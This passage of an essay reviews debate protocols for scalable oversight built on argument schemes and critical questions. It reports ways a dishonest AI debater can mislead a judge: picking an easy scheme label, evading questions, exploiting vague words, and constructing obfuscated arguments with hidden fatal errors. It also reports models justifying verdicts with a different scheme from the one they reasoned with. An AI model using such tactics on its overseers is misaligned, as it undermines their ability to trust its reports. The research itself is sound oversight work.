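The Argument Interchange Format is a proposed standard for storing arguments as graphs. Its information nodes hold statements, and its scheme nodes hold the patterns that link them (Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman, 2017, *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*). A scheme node can represent an inference, a conflict or a preference. The manager's argument from the chemist's memo would have an information node for each premise and one for the conclusion, with an inference node labelled "expert opinion" linking the premises to the conclusion.

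A conflict node can point at a premise, the conclusion or the inference node, so the format can record all three kinds of attack. Groza and Indrie built a website on this format and described it in *Enacting Social Argumentative Machines in Semantic Wikipedia* (2013). In their example, Jim argues that good software costs more. Sally, who knows of a good free program, attacks his inference instead of his conclusion.

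Such a graph is easier for a program to use than for a member of the public. Cerutti and colleagues say that people need significant training to use argument graphs, and propose turning the graphs back into ordinary text. The debate system should therefore keep the graph but give a lay judge sentences to read.

The format stores arguments but does not record who won. *TRACE* would add the verdict, the criticisms and a note of missing evidence to the same record as the argument and its scheme. The share of critical questions answered would be one component of its score for how well an argument fits its scheme. Its list of schemes has version numbers so that later changes do not silently alter old verdicts. *TRACE* makes no claim about performance and leaves testing of its design to future work.

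Another 2026 proposal, *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), comes closer to a working debate. It gives each AI debater a position made up of numbered definitions, assumptions, pieces of evidence and claims, so an opponent can attack "assumption 3" instead of replying to a whole speech. Labeling each node with its argument scheme would allow similar precision, but the labels here describe an item's role in the position.

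### The protocol

Before the debate, the organisers publish a list of schemes with their slots and critical questions. They mark each question as concerning an ordinary premise, an assumption or an exception, which determines who must produce evidence. The debate then runs as follows:

1. The proponent states a conclusion, names a scheme and fills each slot with a complete sentence. This makes a scheme-typed node.
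2. The challenger picks one critical question, says which part of the node it concerns, and supplies any evidence that a question of that type requires.
3. The proponent answers with a new scheme-typed node whose conclusion answers the question, or withdraws the argument.
4. The challenger questions the new node, and the two continue until the challenger has made three challenges or one side has nothing to add.
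5. The judge rules on the last exchange only.

The last rule works because the proponent adds each new node to defend the one above it. If the final answer is good, every node above it stands, back to the first. If it fails, the whole series fails. The judge therefore never has to assess the entire debate.

A challenger who questions a new node, instead of objecting that it misses the point, accepts that it would be a good answer if it were true. The rules therefore need to let her use a challenge to say "That does not answer my question."

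A conclusion attack reverses the roles. The challenger puts forward her own node, such as an argument that lead will rise, and the proponent questions it. The judge can then have an argument on each side, and the rule about the last exchange doesn't cover how to compare them. She needs a proof standard for that, which the organisers should announce in advance.

### The water debate under these rules

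Suppose two models debate whether the switch will raise lead at the tap, and one member of the water board judges. The proponent takes the manager's side. It names its scheme, argument from expert opinion, and fills in the slots. The expert is the utility's chemist, her field is water chemistry, and she states in a memo that the switch will not raise lead at the tap.

The challenger has six questions to choose from and picks the one about the expert's field, asking whether she has ever worked on what water does to pipes. The question concerns an ordinary premise, so the challenger needs no evidence to ask it.

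The proponent can't truthfully say yes. It replies that she has spent a year measuring lead in water treated with chloramine, so she knows about lead in the town's water whatever her field is. It labels this reply "argument from position to know". The challenger picks the question of whether she is in a position to know about water at the tap, and asks where she took her samples.

She took them at the plant. The proponent now argues by analogy that the tap water is the same water that left the plant, so if one is free of lead, the other presumably is too. The challenger uses the question about relevant differences. It cites the utility's records, which list lead pipes in the older streets, and explains that chloramine can break down the crust inside those pipes.

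That is the third and last challenge. The proponent makes one more analogy, arguing that those pipes have been there for forty years and the taps have always tested clean, so the taps will presumably stay clean after the switch.

The judge fills in a short sheet about this final exchange:

| Check | The judge's entry |
|---|---|
| Which part did the last challenge concern? | The step from water at the plant to water at the tap |
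| Did the challenger meet its burden? | Yes, it produced the pipe records and said why they matter |
| Does the last answer address that part? | Only partly. It says the pipes were safe under chlorine |
| If the answer is true, does the challenge lose its force? | No. The challenge is about what chloramine does to the crust |
| Which arguments fail as a result? | Both analogies, her position to know, and the appeal to her expertise |
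| What remains unknown? | Whether the crust would in fact break down in this town |

The slots make the mistake in the last argument easier to see. An analogy needs two cases, and a full description of these two would read "the past forty years, with chlorine" and "the years after the switch, with chloramine". The proponent would then have stated the relevant difference. A less candid proponent would leave out the disinfectants, so the judge should check that each slot contains enough detail.

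The proponent also argued badly at the end. It could have denied that chloramine affects the crust at all and cited a corrosion specialist. The judge would then have faced a dispute about chemistry that she couldn't settle from the transcript, and a check sheet wouldn't have helped much. *TRACE* allows a verdict of "defer", which must name the missing evidence, in this case a test on a few pipes from the older streets. *TRACE* also argues that debate cannot establish more about the effects of an action than the evidence and assumptions in it allow. Two models that have never seen data on these pipes could debate at length without finding out whether the crust will hold.

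The judge has lost a reason to believe that lead levels won't rise, but has not gained a reason to believe that they will. Because the change the manager wants to make could harm people, losing that reason is enough for her to refuse to switch now, but it would not justify telling residents that their water is about to become dangerous.

### How much of the tree one debate covers

Suppose that every answer in the debate is another argument from expert opinion. The challenger can ask six questions about the first argument. Each can lead to an answer with six questions of its own, and each of those to another six:

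6 + 6² + 6³ = 6 + 36 + 216 = 258

A single debate uses three of the 258 possible challenges, or a little over 1 per cent. If the answers use schemes with only three questions each, as in the water debate, the total falls to 6 + 18 + 54 = 78, and the debate still uses three.

The small share is deliberate, because nobody on the board will read 258 exchanges. It also makes the result depend heavily on the challenger's choices. If she picks the most damaging question 80 per cent of the time, she does so at all three levels in only about half of debates (0.8³ = 0.51). The small models described earlier were much worse at this.

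This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because different sequences of questions can lead to the same flaw. In the water debate, the challenger could have started with the question about backup evidence, then asked where the samples came from, and reached the pipes one step sooner. A board could also rerun the debate with a different challenger. This would add at most three challenges, but they could be very useful if the second challenger starts from a different question.

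### An objection that is on no list

In the earlier example, the corrosion engineer's spring tests satisfy all six questions about expert opinion, but they were done before the utility began using a second, more acidic river. How the rules handle an objection about the river depends on how strictly they treat the list of questions.

| Rule | The objection about the second river | The objection "Experts are sometimes wrong" |
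|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Excluded, unless the challenger can fit it under a listed question | Excluded |
| Open list with a higher burden | Allowed if the challenger shows that the source has changed and explains why acidity matters | Excluded, because it gives no special reason to doubt this expert |
| Advisory list | Allowed without conditions | Allowed, and the judge decides what it is worth |

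If the list of critical questions is closed, a challenger might ask whether the engineer's claim rests on evidence about the water people drink today, and say that this is the backup-evidence question. The proponent would reply that she has evidence and that the listed question doesn't mention dates. The debaters would then be arguing about the wording of the list instead of the river. If the judge sided with the proponent, the judge would have to accept a conclusion despite having good reason to doubt it.

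In an example from Tomić, Stefan persuades Håkan, point by point, that an expert who warns against sugar is credible, reliable and in agreement with other experts. Håkan accepts all of it but still won't give up chocolate cake, because newer research suggests that sugar helps intellectual work, which he values more. Stefan complains that Reed and Walton's rules forbid Håkan to back out of a conclusion that follows from what he has accepted. Tomić concludes that the rule has to change, since new information can always defeat a conclusion of this kind. A closed list of critical questions would give Stefan the same unfair advantage.

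An advisory list avoids this problem because it only reminds the debaters what to ask. But it doesn't settle what counts as a fair challenge, which was the main reason for bringing schemes into the debate, so the judge would again have to decide for herself how much "Experts are sometimes wrong" should count.

The open list with a higher burden is the best of these rules, if the burden isn't too high. The challenger should have to give evidence for the fact she raises and a reason why it could matter, but she shouldn't have to prove how it would cause harm, because that would exclude objections like the one about Washington's pipes. A judge who wants a more general test can ask whether the premises are relevant, acceptable, and together sufficient, the three criteria from informal logic to which Godden and Walton (2007) relate critical questions. The engineer's spring tests are relevant and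 true, but they aren't sufficient now that the water has changed.

Under a higher burden, however, a challenger who suspects that the source has changed but has no access to the utility's records will lose. The rules could reduce this problem by letting her ask for records that only the other side holds.

The list can also grow between debates. Groza and Indrie let users of their website create new schemes, with premises, a conclusion and critical questions. After the water debate, the organisers could add "Have the relevant facts changed since the expert looked?" to the list. Debaters in the next town could then ask that question even under a closed list, though the addition would come too late for the water debate.

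### A debater who picks the easiest scheme

A dishonest proponent can choose a scheme to avoid certain critical questions. For example, it might present the chemist as someone who simply knows about the town's water. Its argument would then face the three questions for argument from position to know instead of the six for argument from expert opinion. Those three don't cover whether other experts agree or whether she has any evidence.

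The relabelling does limited damage in the water debate because the challenger can still ask whether she is in a position to know about lead at the tap, and that question leads to the plant samples. It would do more damage if the source were a chemist who had studied pipes but was offering only a hunch, since nobody could expose the hunch by asking the backup-evidence question.

Having the judge reject wrong labels would be a poor use of her time, because even trained annotators often disagree about labels, and a lay judge could end up hearing a debate about how to classify arguments. *TRACE*'s score for how well an argument fits its scheme has the same weakness, because somebody must be able to tell which scheme is right.

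A better rule lets the challenger add a second label, so no one has to decide which label is correct. If she can fill every slot of another scheme from what the proponent has said, she may use that scheme's questions too. The proponent has mentioned the chemist's field, so she may ask the expert-opinion questions. A visitor who asks a passer-by for directions can't ask them, because the passer-by has no field of expertise to put in the slot.

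The organisers should also leave out schemes that have no critical questions, at least until somebody writes some, because a proponent could pick one and face no listed questions. By Lumer's count, this rule would remove almost half of the entries in the 2008 catalogue.

### A debater who asks or claims too much

On Groza and Indrie's website, a question blocks an argument's conclusion until someone clears up the issue. Idle questions could therefore keep any argument blocked, and an AI debater could ask them faster than any person.

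The simplest defence against idle questions is to limit the challenger to three challenges, because each idle question then uses up a third of them. The burdens of proof also help, since she can't question the chemist's honesty without evidence. But a challenger with four good objections has to drop one, so the limit should be higher for long or complicated arguments.

Instructions alone are a weaker defence. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents propose different interpretations of stored memories and may attack one another's proposals. Because an agent that attacks everything makes the system useless, its designers told the agents to attack only for a genuine reason connected with the user's query. Across four queries, three agents made zero, two, three and six attacks. It is encouraging that they did not always attack, but six is the maximum if each agent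 may attack each of the others once, so on one query every agent attacked every other. Unlike debaters, these agents also had no prize to win.

A proponent can overwhelm the judge too, by piling up claims. In Giovannelli and Kent's system, a position with *n* claims of average strength *s̄* has an overall strength, by default, of

s̄ × n / (n + 1)

One claim with a strength of 0.9 gives a total of 0.45, while four claims with a strength of 0.6 each give a higher total of 0.48. The formula favors positions with broad support, and opponents can reduce the strength of weak claims by attacking them. But a challenger with three challenges can't attack all four claims. Under the protocol above, the proponent should therefore have to defend one argument at a time, with a separate debate for each of the manager's reasons.

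Counting attacks has a similar drawback. Grossi and Modgil show how to make the usual test of acceptability stricter, for example by requiring at least two counterattacks against every attacker. This requirement would reward a challenger for making many separate attacks, each of which the proponent would have to answer twice.

### A debater who doesn't answer

The proponent might be asked whether the chemist has ever worked on pipes and reply that she is among the most respected scientists in the region. The protocol's third rule excludes this reply, even if it is true, because the conclusion of the new node has to answer the question. Being respected does not mean that she has worked on pipes or that her field covers them.

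A sympathetic judge might fill the gap herself by assuming that such a respected scientist must know about pipes. *TRACE* records whether each part of an argument was stated at the outset, supplied in reply to a question, or reconstructed by the evaluator. A reconstructed part improves only the evaluator's version of the argument, so the judge should not credit the proponent with any step she added herself.

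Ambiguous words are harder to deal with. The proponent could say that chloramine is "safe", let the challenger argue that it is unsafe at the tap, and then explain that it meant safe at the plant. The best protection is cross-examination. Before attacking the claim, the challenger makes the proponent choose a meaning, and the proponent must then keep to it. Asking what a word means should not count as one of the three challenges, or the proponent could use up the challenger's turns by being vague.

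The rules also need to let an honest debater change its mind. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites an observation by Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe that a dialogue becomes pointless if an arguer keeps hedging or never retracts anything. If conceding the point about pipes meant losing the whole debate, the proponent would have a strong incentive to be evasive. It should be able to narrow its claim to "Lead will not rise in the newer streets" and continue. The board would then know which part of the town the manager's argument still covers.

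### Flaws that neither side can find

All these remedies assume that a good challenger can find the flaw, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano discovered this after testing debate with human debaters and judges and improving its rules to fix several problems. They called it the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution.

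*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with the question of whether a number is prime. Suppose that *x* is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Fast tests can show that *x* is not prime without finding either factor, so both debaters know the truth, but the dishonest one says that *x* is prime. It divides the possible divisors up to the square root of *x* into a thousand ranges and claims that each one contains no divisor.

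Exactly one of those thousand claims is false. The honest debater would have to factor *x* to identify it, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either, but doesn't need to. If the honest debater guesses, it will probably pick a true claim and lose. Bob could always find the half with the wrong count in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game only because they assumed perfect play.

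Keeping questions whole isn't enough to avoid the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short for an AI system but far too long to examine in full when written out in steps a person could judge. The debaters can explore only a small part of the long version, and a dishonest debater can hide the error in the rest.

Naming schemes does not remove the difficulty of finding an error in a long argument. Suppose the manager has a computer model of the town's pipes, and the proponent presents the model's prediction about lead as a chain of a thousand scheme-typed nodes, one of which contains a wrong figure. Every node has its slots filled, and the proponent can give plausible answers to the critical questions about any of them. The challenger can use the labels to choose questions for each step, but she still has to know which step to question. The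 labels could even make the problem worse, because a judge may find a thousand neatly labelled steps more convincing than a vague speech.

A challenger can get around some of these arguments with a conclusion attack. If the utility runs chloraminated water through one of the old pipes and finds lead, the challenger can present that result without finding the wrong figure in the model. The judge then has to trust a short, direct test over a long calculation, which seems reasonable if the test was done properly. Many debates, though, won't have a test that a layperson can understand. The rules could also limit the length of an argument, but honest debaters would then be unable to defend true claims that need long arguments.

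In prover-estimator debate, the prover still breaks a claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to identify the false one. The prover must then pick a part and dispute its estimate, and the debate continues on that part.

In the example with *x*, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9 per cent. The expected number of false claims is then 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the estimates indicate an error in the argument without locating it. The prover can't locate the error either, so it can't pick out the range for which 99.9 per cent is a bad estimate. Hiding the error again at the next level doesn't help the prover much, because with *q* parts at each level, the estimator's probability would then be off by at most 1/*q*².

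The restriction mainly affects honest provers. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the 2025 protocol avoids obfuscated arguments for problems that divide into parts stably enough that, roughly, small errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer. A long chain in which every step is necessary can fail that test even if all its steps are true. If a chain has a thousand independent steps, each with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance that all are true is about 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99.99 per cent per step it is about 90 per cent, so a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step would decide the debate.

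The manager would do better with a few separate lines of evidence, such as a pipe test and the records of a similar town, so that his case doesn't depend on every step of one model. An estimator could perhaps combine the two approaches by lowering its probability for any step where the answers to the critical questions are weak, but it would still have a thousand steps to assess.

### Whether anyone has tested such rules

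Three searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no experiment in which two AI debaters argued before a judge under rules based on argument schemes. The searches did not cover journals or the wider web, so one may exist there.

The closest work found is *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. It presents a four-phase protocol that asks a model critical questions matching the scheme of its own moral argument and scores its replies. The paper reports no known earlier use of Walton's framework to evaluate the moral reasoning of language models. The protocol questions a single respondent, so it can't show what happens when an opponent benefits from asking idle questions or a proponent benefits from choosing an easy scheme label.

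Most research on debates between AI agents has used much simpler rules. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies found in searches up to July 2025. They conclude that the field has settled on a narrow design in which agents pass each other their full text and usually decide by voting. Researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

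Debate experiments from 2026 have mostly studied other questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers for use in training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for judges' beliefs before the debate to isolate the debate's effect. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two sides work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. In the water case, that point might be whether the older streets have lead pipes, and the two sides could reach it without naming a scheme. A trial of scheme-based rules should therefore compare them with this method as well as with ordinary debate.

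## Whether critical questions make judges more accurate and more uniform

If every member of the water board gets the same transcript and the same list of critical questions, their verdicts may become more uniform without becoming more accurate.

The corrosion engineer's spring tests satisfy all six questions about expert opinion, but they predate the second river. Two members who work through the list will both wrongly accept her conclusion. Without the list, one of them might have thought of the new river and correctly voted against the switch, though the two would then have disagreed.

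Suppose a judge without a list is right in 70 per cent of debates with a yes-or-no answer, and different judges make their mistakes independently. Two such judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of debates. If judges who share a list always reach the same verdict, and that verdict is right in 70 per cent of debates, agreement rises to 100 per cent but accuracy stays the same.

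| | Each judge is right | Two judges agree | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list, independent mistakes | 70% | 58% | 78% |
| Shared list, identical verdicts | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The list of critical questions makes the judges perfectly uniform but no more accurate, so it removes the benefit of a panel. When each judge is right in 70 per cent of debates, the majority of three independent judges is right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78 per cent, but three judges who always agree are right in 70 per cent, the same as one judge.

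Low agreement between judges limits their accuracy. When two judges disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so judges who agree in only 58 per cent of debates can't be right more than 79 per cent of the time on average. A shared list of critical questions can remove that limit by getting them to agree more often, but whether accuracy then rises depends on whether the questions lead the judges to the flaw in the argument.

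### Two model judges and 200 moral dilemmas

The closest existing study is *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, from September 2026. The researchers gave nine language models 200 moral dilemmas, chosen because none has a clearly preferable answer, and tested how well each model could defend its verdict. The protocol has four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced beforehand from the justification it presents to the reader, and treat them as two texts.
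2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 names the main scheme in each text and rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma. It chooses from thirteen schemes common in moral argument, with about 45 more in reserve.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers.

The judges check whether the model's claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, first for each answer and then for the defence as a whole. A score of 1 means the defence does not meet the criterion, 2 that it partly does and 3 that it fully does. A single 1 means the defence fails. The judges also score whether the model kept a stable position, but this score doesn't count towards failure.

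Two judges scoring two texts from each of nine models on each of 200 dilemmas would have produced 7,200 scores. The researchers could not score GPT-5.4's reasoning because its provider encrypts it, which removed 400 scores. Refusals and technical errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778 scores, or 3,389 pairs. The two judges agreed on whether there was a failure in 89.6 per cent of the pairs, and 18.2 per cent of the scores were failures.

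Because failures were uncommon, the judges would often have agreed by chance. If each failed 18.2 per cent of the defences at random, then:

pₑ = 0.182² + 0.818² ≈ 0.702

κ = (0.896 − 0.702) / (1 − 0.702) ≈ 0.65

A kappa of 0.65 is good agreement, though less striking than 89.6 per cent. It is approximate because the paper gives only a combined failure rate for the two judges, so the calculation assumes that they were equally strict. Under the appendix's definition, the judges also disagree if they differ on whether the defence failed any single criterion, even if both failed it for different reasons, so they may have agreed somewhat more often on a simple pass or fail.

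The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8 per cent of its cells and Llama 3.3 in 50.6 per cent, together accounting for about two thirds of all failures. The judges disagreed about 29 per cent of Claude's defences and 30 per cent of Llama's. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.4 for each of them, compared with 0.75 or more for each of the other seven. Llama's problem was partly technical, because it often did not follow the format for marking its answer and the judges scored the muddled output. Claude was judging its own work, but GPT-5.4 failed Claude for an insufficient overall defence about as often as Claude did.

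For the water board, the most important limitation is that both judges worked with critical questions. They read the same questions and answers and used the same scoring rubric. No second group scored the defences in another way, so we can't tell whether the questions raised agreement, lowered it or made no difference.

The choice of scheme could not cause disagreement either, because one model picked the scheme for every judge. If the judges had picked their own, they would sometimes have asked different questions, as the board members did when one took the argument as an appeal to the engineers next door and the other took it as an analogy.

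The study also does not measure accuracy, since the dilemmas have no correct answers. The researchers chose such dilemmas because they wanted a standard that works where nobody can check a verdict. People reviewed only the 352 disagreements, so they could not catch a mistake that both judges had made.

### Switching schemes and hedging late

The study also found that models often justified a verdict with a different scheme from the one they had used to reach it, which matters for the design of a debate. Depending on the model, the reasoning and the justification used the same scheme in only 58 to 80 per cent of cases. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme in both, but argument from consequences rose from about 8 per cent of the reasoning texts to about 16 per cent of the justifications. The researchers call this "rhetorical recoding" and suggest that consequences are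 easier to defend in a short public text.

It would be a problem for a debate if a model argued from a different scheme than the one it reasoned with, because changing the scheme also changes the critical questions. Suppose a model concludes that the board should switch because it values low cost, but tells the board only about by-products. The board will ask about side effects and will not discuss whether saving money is worth the risk.

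Some of the switching may come from the labelling, however, because a model might label the same text differently a second time. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. The average match across the models was 72 per cent, but one scheme dominates both texts, so two labels chosen at random in the observed proportions would match about half the time. After adjusting for chance, a 72 per cent match corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.45.

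The second finding is that defences that gave weak grounds for their answers hedged more than the rest, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9. Length did not explain the difference. Models contradicted themselves or gave up their original argument in only 2.1 per cent of cells. More often, they stated a verdict plainly but began to qualify it when asked the critical questions, and the judges marked them down.

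A judge should mark down a debater that becomes vague to escape a question, but not one that concedes the point about pipes and narrows its claim to the newer streets. The researchers acknowledge that their rubric can't distinguish justified narrowing from evasion, so a judge's sheet for the water debate would need an extra entry for the evidence that led the debater to narrow its claim.

### Critical questions as steps in a model's reasoning

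A model can also ask itself critical questions before it answers, and researchers have compared results with and without this use of them. In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) had five models write a plan for solving a problem and check it against eight questions. One is "Are the premises supported by evidence or accepted facts?", and another is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If at least seven answers are positive, the model follows the plan. Otherwise it starts again, and after five attempts the pass mark drops to five out of eight.

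The eight questions come from Toulmin's general model of argument and are the same for every problem, so the experiment tests a generic checklist rather than the questions specific to particular schemes. Each model answered 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions, and GPT-4o marked the answers out of ten. Scores averaged about 5 per cent higher with the checklist than with direct answers or the usual instruction to think step by step.

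For two of the models, the researchers also tested the plan without the checklist:

| Model and subject | Direct answer | Plan only | Plan and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning | 8.05 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron 51B, reasoning | 6.75 | 6.85 | 7.30 |
| Nemotron 51B, mathematics | 8.75 | 9.00 | 9.15 |

On average, the plan accounts for nearly half of the gain. The checklist accounts for the rest, a quarter of a mark out of ten, which is a small effect to detect with 20 answers per score. The gap of 0.1 in the first row amounts to two marks across 20 answers. The checklist version also allowed retries and the plan-only version did not, so some of the benefit may come from having more than one attempt. The researchers sometimes prompted GPT-4o again when they thought it had penalised length or misread the reference answer,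 which could have introduced some bias.

Castagna and colleagues also noticed that the checklist helped a model select an answer it could already give, and they saw no sign that it led to wholly new ones. Similarly, asking "Are the premises supported by accepted facts?" can stop a board that has never heard of lead pipes from relying on a claim it knows to be doubtful, but the board won't learn from the question what chloramine does to the crust in a pipe.

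*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used questions that do belong to argument schemes. One model proposes a medical decision, and another checks it with the scheme's critical questions, such as whether the treatment has side effects and whether there are alternatives. If the proposal is rejected, a new argument is made against it. A conventional program then uses a Dung-style theory of argumentation to work out which of the competing arguments are acceptable.

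In one of their cases, an 18-year-old woman with a tremor needs a drug to prevent headaches. The system proposes propranolol, verapamil and valproic acid. Objections about side effects rule out valproic acid because it could make the tremor worse. The critical questions eliminate one bad option but don't determine which of the other two to prescribe.

The researchers tested the system on 300 questions from each of two collections. The figures for GPT-4, the stronger of their two models, are:

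| Questions | Direct answer | Step by step | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exams | 67.8% | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Biomedical research abstracts | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% |

The improvement on the exams is too large to be due to chance, although the smaller one on the abstracts could be. But besides the critical questions, the full system has several rounds of argument and a separate program for resolving conflicts, so it might have done just as well if the second model's only question had been "What is wrong with this?" Stronger models have since replaced all those used in these two studies, and may already apply such questions without being told to.

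### Essay scores and lessons about fallacies

Research on grading bears more directly on human judgement. Song, Heilman and colleagues (2014), in *Applying Argumentation Schemes for Essay Scoring*, studied 600 essays from an American graduate school admission test. Each essay criticises a short argument that the test provides. In one sample argument, the president of a car company proposes to discontinue its oldest models and make sporty cars, because the number of new drivers is growing. A good writer might ask whether new drivers want sporty cars.

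The researchers adapted three schemes and listed 16 kinds of critical question. They had to merge some of Walton's schemes because people confused those that involve causes. Four trained annotators marked every passage that raised one of the questions. All four independently marked 80 of the essays, 40 on each of two test topics. Their average kappa for the common categories was usually between 0.55 and 0.85, but only 0.35 for questions about whether a plan was well defined.

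To see whether the marks mattered, Song and colleagues tried to predict the scores that human graders had given. They started with a program that measures grammar, vocabulary, organisation and similar features, and added the share of each essay that raised critical questions:

| Correlation with human scores | First topic | Second topic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing features only | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| With the separate categories of question | 0.866 | 0.817 |
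| With the share that raised any critical question | 0.866 | 0.821 |

Both topics showed an improvement, but a difference of 0.014 means very little when each test used only 40 essays. The single measure did as well as the separate categories, which suggests that knowing whether a writer had raised a relevant question was about as useful as knowing which one.

The graders never saw the list of critical questions, so the study can't show that a list would improve their grading. At most, it shows that experienced graders already reward essays that raise such questions. The annotators' agreement is more useful to the water board, because it shows that people with training and a list written for the argument in front of them can usually recognise the same question in a text. The annotators had questions tailored to each topic as well as general ones. A board could likewise add "Did the neighbouring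 town have lead pipes?" to the general question about relevant differences, but somebody would first have to think of lead pipes as a possible difference.

Teaching people to question arguments might help in cases nobody has prepared for. Shi, Wang and colleagues built an AI tutor for this in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026). The tutor discusses a fallacious passage from a US presidential debate with a learner who believes the passage is sound. At each turn it looks for the weakest part of the learner's reply and asks for evidence, challenges an unstated assumption or gives a counter-argument. In one exchange, the learner believes a candidate is unsuitable because of a friend's scandals, and the tutor asks for examples of the friend's actions harming the candidate's work.

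Twenty people used the tutor and rated it higher than ordinary language models that had no such teaching strategy. The tutor also did better than these models in automatic tests with simulated students. The human ratings measure how good people thought the tutor was, not whether they went on to judge new arguments correctly.

In the researchers' pilot study, GPT-4o played the teacher without a strategy. It never explicitly challenged the student in 53 per cent of the dialogues, and in 43 per cent it named a fallacy without properly explaining it. A label such as "argument from position to know" would be just as unhelpful to a member of the water board who had never seen the term.

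### What debate achieves without critical questions

Critical questions are worth adding only if they improve on ordinary debate, which has had mixed results. Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues (2024), found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which reviews both studies, explains that Kenton and colleagues found weaker effects the same year when the judge had all the information.

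Debate's advantage may come partly from being compared with a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the consultant in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In an earlier experiment, human judges made many errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Someone who heard only the manager's case might make the same kind of mistake.

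*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The debates were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between the statements before and after the debate.

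| Judge and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The 16-point gain for people is substantial, but it only took them from below chance (50%) to somewhat above it, so a good list of questions could still help them a lot. The model judges started much higher, and debate made one of them more accurate and the other apparently less accurate.

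The same researchers found that a weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result for human judges in the study. Discussion among copies of the same model worked less well. Minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when those with the right answer had been more confident. The copies ended up agreeing more, but too often on the wrong answer. The pattern reversed in mixed panels. Critical questions could remove the advantage of a mixed panel if they made its members reason alike.

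*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests one way critical questions might make judges more accurate. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

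In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking after seeing the critic's opinion. It treated the criticism as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify. Critical questions might help with this because they specify what to verify. On the water board, a judge who reads "The challenger says the town has lead pipes" might just note the disagreement, but one who has to write down what the utility's records show will look at them. Five pairings are too few to be sure of the pattern, and the questions couldn't help if the critic had no more knowledge than the judge.

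In that study, removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, because one independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit. If this held for the water debate, one good question about the pipes might help the judge almost as much as three. But the judge of a coding problem can test a criticism directly, while a lay board would probably need the challenger to follow up an evasive answer.

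### Whether a model judge follows a checklist

Model judges are often given written criteria. Shi and colleagues used QwQ-32B to decide whether a tutor had made any of eight types of mistake, including failing to refute a bad argument and failing to ask for evidence. They compared its decisions with labels that three people had agreed on, using 30 dialogues for each type. Its average F1 score was above 73 per cent. Because the labellers had found the task difficult, the researchers then inspected the labels and put the model's accuracy at 80 per cent or more for every type of mistake.

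So a model can apply a list of simple criteria reasonably well. But every judge had the list, as in the moral-dilemma study, so the experiment doesn't show how much the list contributed. Other criteria are harder for a model to apply, as Calvo Figueras and Agerri found when they asked 2024 models to label critical questions.

The two results may differ because checking whether the tutor asked for evidence means finding something in a text, while deciding whether a question could weaken an argument means working out what would follow from the possible answers. The sheet in the water debate has both kinds of entry. A model could probably fill in "Which part did the last challenge concern?" more reliably than "If the answer is true, does the challenge lose its force?", but the verdict depends on the second entry.

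### The missing experiment

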